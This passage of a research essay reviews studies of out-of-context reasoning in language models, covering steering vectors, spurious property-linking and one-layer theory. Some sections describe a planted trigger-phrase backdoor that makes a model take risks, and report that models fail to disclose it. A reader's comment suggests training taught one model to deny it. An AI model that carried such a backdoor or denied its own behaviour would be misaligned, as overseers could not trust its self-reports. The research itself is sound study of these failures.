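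It is less obvious why training would find such a widely shared direction rather than one that works only on gambles. The design of the data probably helps. *Interim Research Report*, an earlier write-up of the risk experiments, describes 288 questions such as whether to post a meme that will certainly get 100 likes or one that will get either 1,000 or none. The risky option was randomly A or B, so a fixed vector couldn't lower the loss on all the questions by favouring one letter. It had to use what the model already computes from the prompt about which option is the gamble.

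Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation as a "fuzzy hypothesis". They suggest that the model already represents the hidden concept and uses that representation for many purposes, and that finetuning steers the model towards it. The risk vectors fit this hypothesis well. The words in the model's vocabulary closest to the vector extracted from a safety-trained model included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vector for Tokyo, however, was closest to fragments like "teger" and "URI", which mean nothing in this context.

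For a city, an obvious vector to expect is the model's activity on "London" minus its activity on "City 12345". Adding that vector in an early layer works, but the trained vectors hardly resembled it. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starts didn't resemble each other much either. Many different vectors evidently have the same effect, so finetuning need not find one particular vector that the model already uses for London.

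Bozoukov and colleagues found almost no similarity between the vectors for risky choices and insecure code, and concluded that the model represents the two kinds of self-awareness separately. The low similarity is weak evidence for this if two vectors for the same function can also be dissimilar. Their transfer test is more convincing, since a vector from one task produced few correct self-descriptions on the other.

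### One hidden concept and several

A steering vector suits a task like Locations, where the model only has to learn that a label stands for one familiar city. Once the activations at the label resemble those for Paris, the model's later layers can produce answers about Paris's food or country as they normally would.

Mixture of Functions lacks both of these advantages. It has no label at which to add a vector, and the hidden value is a pair of functions, such as $x-1$ and $3x$. A vector halfway between the vectors for the two functions need not represent "one of these two". If the vectors combined as the functions do, the midpoint would represent $2x-0.5$, which is neither function. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs, so finetuning can produce the required behaviour, but the model probably had no existing concept of the pair that it could describe.

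This explanation is only a plausible extension of the steering-vector account, because Wang and colleagues didn't test Mixture of Functions, Coins or Parity Learning. Their closest test was a backdoor, in which the model had to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and avoid them otherwise. Adding the same learned vector with and without the trigger was enough to produce this behavior almost perfectly.

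A tentative explanation is that the vector may change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the model picks up risk-related information from the trigger if it is present. Restoring the original model's attention queries at the last token in every layer stopped the backdoor from working, which supports this explanation.

But neither the steered models nor the LoRA models could report that they had a backdoor, and they did worse than the original model on questions about backdoors. As with Mixture of Functions, the models learned a conditional behaviour but couldn't describe it. That fits the idea that a single constant trait is easier to describe, though the evidence comes from one task on one model.

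### Linking properties with and without a cause

The second study, *Generalization or Hallucination*, by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, examined how a model extends a pattern from some people to others. Suppose a model trains on three facts: one person lives in Paris, the same person speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris. It may conclude that Raul speaks French. If the second fact is instead that the first person codes in Java, the model may conclude that Raul does too. Huang and colleagues argue that the same process produces both inferences.

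The researchers tested this on five pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data described 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared one property, such as a city, but the data gave a second property, such as a language, for only four people in each group. The models had to supply the second property for the other 16. In the column for swapped languages, the researchers matched each city with a wrong language. The scores are the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best.

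| Model | City and its language | City and swapped language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

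All five models did very well on the real languages, but their results for the arbitrary links are more mixed than the phrase "the same process" suggests. Five of the ten candidates were of the right kind, so a model that had learned only to name a colour, and picked one at random, would average 2, where lower is better. Half of the 20 scores for arbitrary links are below 1, which is clearly better than guessing, but three are above 2. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and link and reported the best result, so the scores somewhat overstate the models' performance.

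The effect also appeared with the names of real people. Huang and colleagues took 500 names from a public question set, paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random, and gave the sport for half of the people. Guessing among the sports would give an average rank of 4.5. Gemma averaged 0.68 and Qwen 3.30, with OLMo and Mistral in between. Llama averaged 2.29, but the standard error of 4.26 makes that result very weak evidence.

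The comparison doesn't isolate causation, because the models already knew which languages people speak in those cities. A fairer test would use a causal link that is new to the model. "Hallucination" is also a slightly harsh word for the other cases. In the training data, every Brazilian whose programming language was given used the same one, so expecting the next Brazilian to use it too is ordinary induction. This induction fails when four people share a trait by accident, and the model can't tell from the data whether a shared trait is accidental.

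### The result for one layer

Huang and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a model with one attention layer, which let them work out why it happens. The layer has a value matrix, which extracts information from a token, and an output matrix, which turns that information into scores for the next token. Theorists often multiply the two into a single matrix, which simplifies the mathematics without changing what the model can represent.

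Keeping the matrices separate changes what the model learns. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, giving the second property for only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices correctly predicted the second property for the other 60 people.

The reason is that gradient descent tends towards small weights, and the two versions measure size differently. Take a table with columns for Alice and Raul and rows for "Paris" and "French". Training fixes three of the scores at 1 and leaves open $x$, the score for Raul speaking French:

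$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a single matrix, training favours a small sum of squares, here $3 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With two matrices, training favours a product with a small nuclear norm. As in the identity-bridge example, that norm is smallest at $x = 1$, so the model predicts that Raul speaks French. The calculation is the same if "French" is replaced with "Java".

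For the full one-layer problem, Huang and colleagues proved that the correct answer for a new person leads every wrong one by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of people in a group with both properties given and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number with only the first. The lead on training examples is at least 1. With four people of the first kind and 16 of the second, as in the tests on pretrained models, the guaranteed lead is 0.5. It is above zero as soon as one person has both properties, which is why a few examples can be enough for a true link or a false one. The proof assumes equal groups, fixed attention and no exceptions to the pattern, and it covers a single layer with a simplified form of attention.

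### What the accounts predict

Neither account directly explains why larger models would do better. If finetuning steers a model towards a concept it already has, size should matter mainly for concepts that small models represent badly. That would explain why a 9-billion-parameter model can describe its preference for risk perfectly while other tasks seem to need larger models. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving several sizes of one model a familiar and an unfamiliar concept to infer. Wen and colleagues think size matters because general solutions compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity, but they compared sizes mainly in tests that used only prompts.

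Betley, Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4o had some ability to report a backdoor, but Gemma 3 12B failed to do so. *Interim Research Report* suggests that Gemma 3 12B may be too small, or that the original result was partly luck. In a comment on the report, a reader proposed that training the model to play safe without the trigger had also taught it to deny having a backdoor. The researchers replied that they had also tried the original design, in which the model behaves normally without the trigger, and it failed too.

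There is better evidence about the effect of the finetuning method. If the useful change is a single vector, training more weights shouldn't be necessary, and it might hurt by giving the model other ways to fit the data. In Gemma, LoRA adapters on every layer produced almost no out-of-context success on Functions and Locations, whereas an adapter on one well-chosen layer worked. The right layer differed by task. It was an early one for the function $3x+2$, while only layers 14 to 16 gave much success for Tokyo. Wang and colleagues think the larger set of adapters overfitted. If a replication with adapters on every layer fails, the cause might therefore be the adapters rather than the model.

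Bozoukov and colleagues' larger adapters did better on Make Me Say, however, so smaller adapters aren't always better. Both groups trained only LoRA adapters and vectors, so their results can't show whether full finetuning also amounts to adding a vector. The one-layer theory suggests that full finetuning should still link shared properties, since ordinary transformers keep the two matrices separate.

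The prediction about existing concepts has the most indirect support. GPT-3.5 did well with famous cities and mistook Ankara for Istanbul, and all five of Huang and colleagues' models did better with real languages than with swapped ones. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the ability came and went in OLMo 3 because the underlying representations broke and recovered during pretraining. In their prompt tests, how well a checkpoint generalised varied by dataset. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation in performance across checkpoints was only 0.43. One could test the conjecture by taking a checkpoint that fails Locations, adding the difference between its activations on "Paris" and on the label, and seeing whether it can then answer the questions.

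Some results don't fit a strict version of this prediction. GPT-3.5 could define $x + 883$, which it is unlikely to have stored as a separate concept, and several models in Huang and colleagues' experiments learned arbitrary links between countries and programming languages. A model seems to need familiar parts, such as addition or Brazil, but it can learn a new connection between them.

### Whether this is reasoning

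If finetuning only makes "City 50337" act like "Paris" inside the model, the model answers questions about City 50337's food the way it always answered questions about Paris. A critic can fairly say that this explains the effect without showing that the model reasons. The critic could add that the process isn't sensitive to reasons, since it concludes that Raul codes in Java as readily as it concludes that he speaks French.

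*Interim Research Report* found that one vector changed both the model's choices and its self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, and that removing the word "you" from the questions made little difference. The researchers took this as a sign that there may be no separate mechanism for self-awareness. One commenter replied that even without "you", a question like "which is better, safety or risk?" still asks about the model's tendencies, and that the weaker effect on self-descriptions left open the possibility of "something else". The researchers agreed that their evidence was inconclusive, but said that effect sizes on different sets of questions can't be compared.

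Evans answers the broader objection by suggesting that, in some inductive cases, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. On this view, the vector is the conclusion of an inference made during training. No single distance identifies City 50337, so training had to combine many distances, even if the result looks simple. Treutlein and colleagues similarly conclude that the models probably learn the hidden value during finetuning.

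I find this reply convincing as a defence of the word "inference", but less convincing for "reasoning". Fitting a line to a set of points also combines many observations into one conclusion, and few people would call that reasoning. Unlike a fitted line, the finetuned model can name the concept it learned and use it to answer questions it never trained on. But the steering-vector account suggests that this is because pretraining had already connected the concept to the rest of what the model had learned.

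A single vector may not explain harder cases, such as the GPT-4o models that reported randomly generated decision weights. Those weights don't correspond to one familiar trait that a vector could steer towards, and none of these studies examined those models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studied a related ability, detecting when researchers have altered a model's internal activity, and found that it depends on computation spread across several directions.

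The distinction matters for Evans's worry about deleted facts. If inductive success mostly means finding a concept the model already has, a model could easily recover the identity of a famous city from indirect clues. But to recover the procedure for making a pathogen, it would have to assemble many known steps in the right order, and none of the steering-vector experiments tested anything like that.
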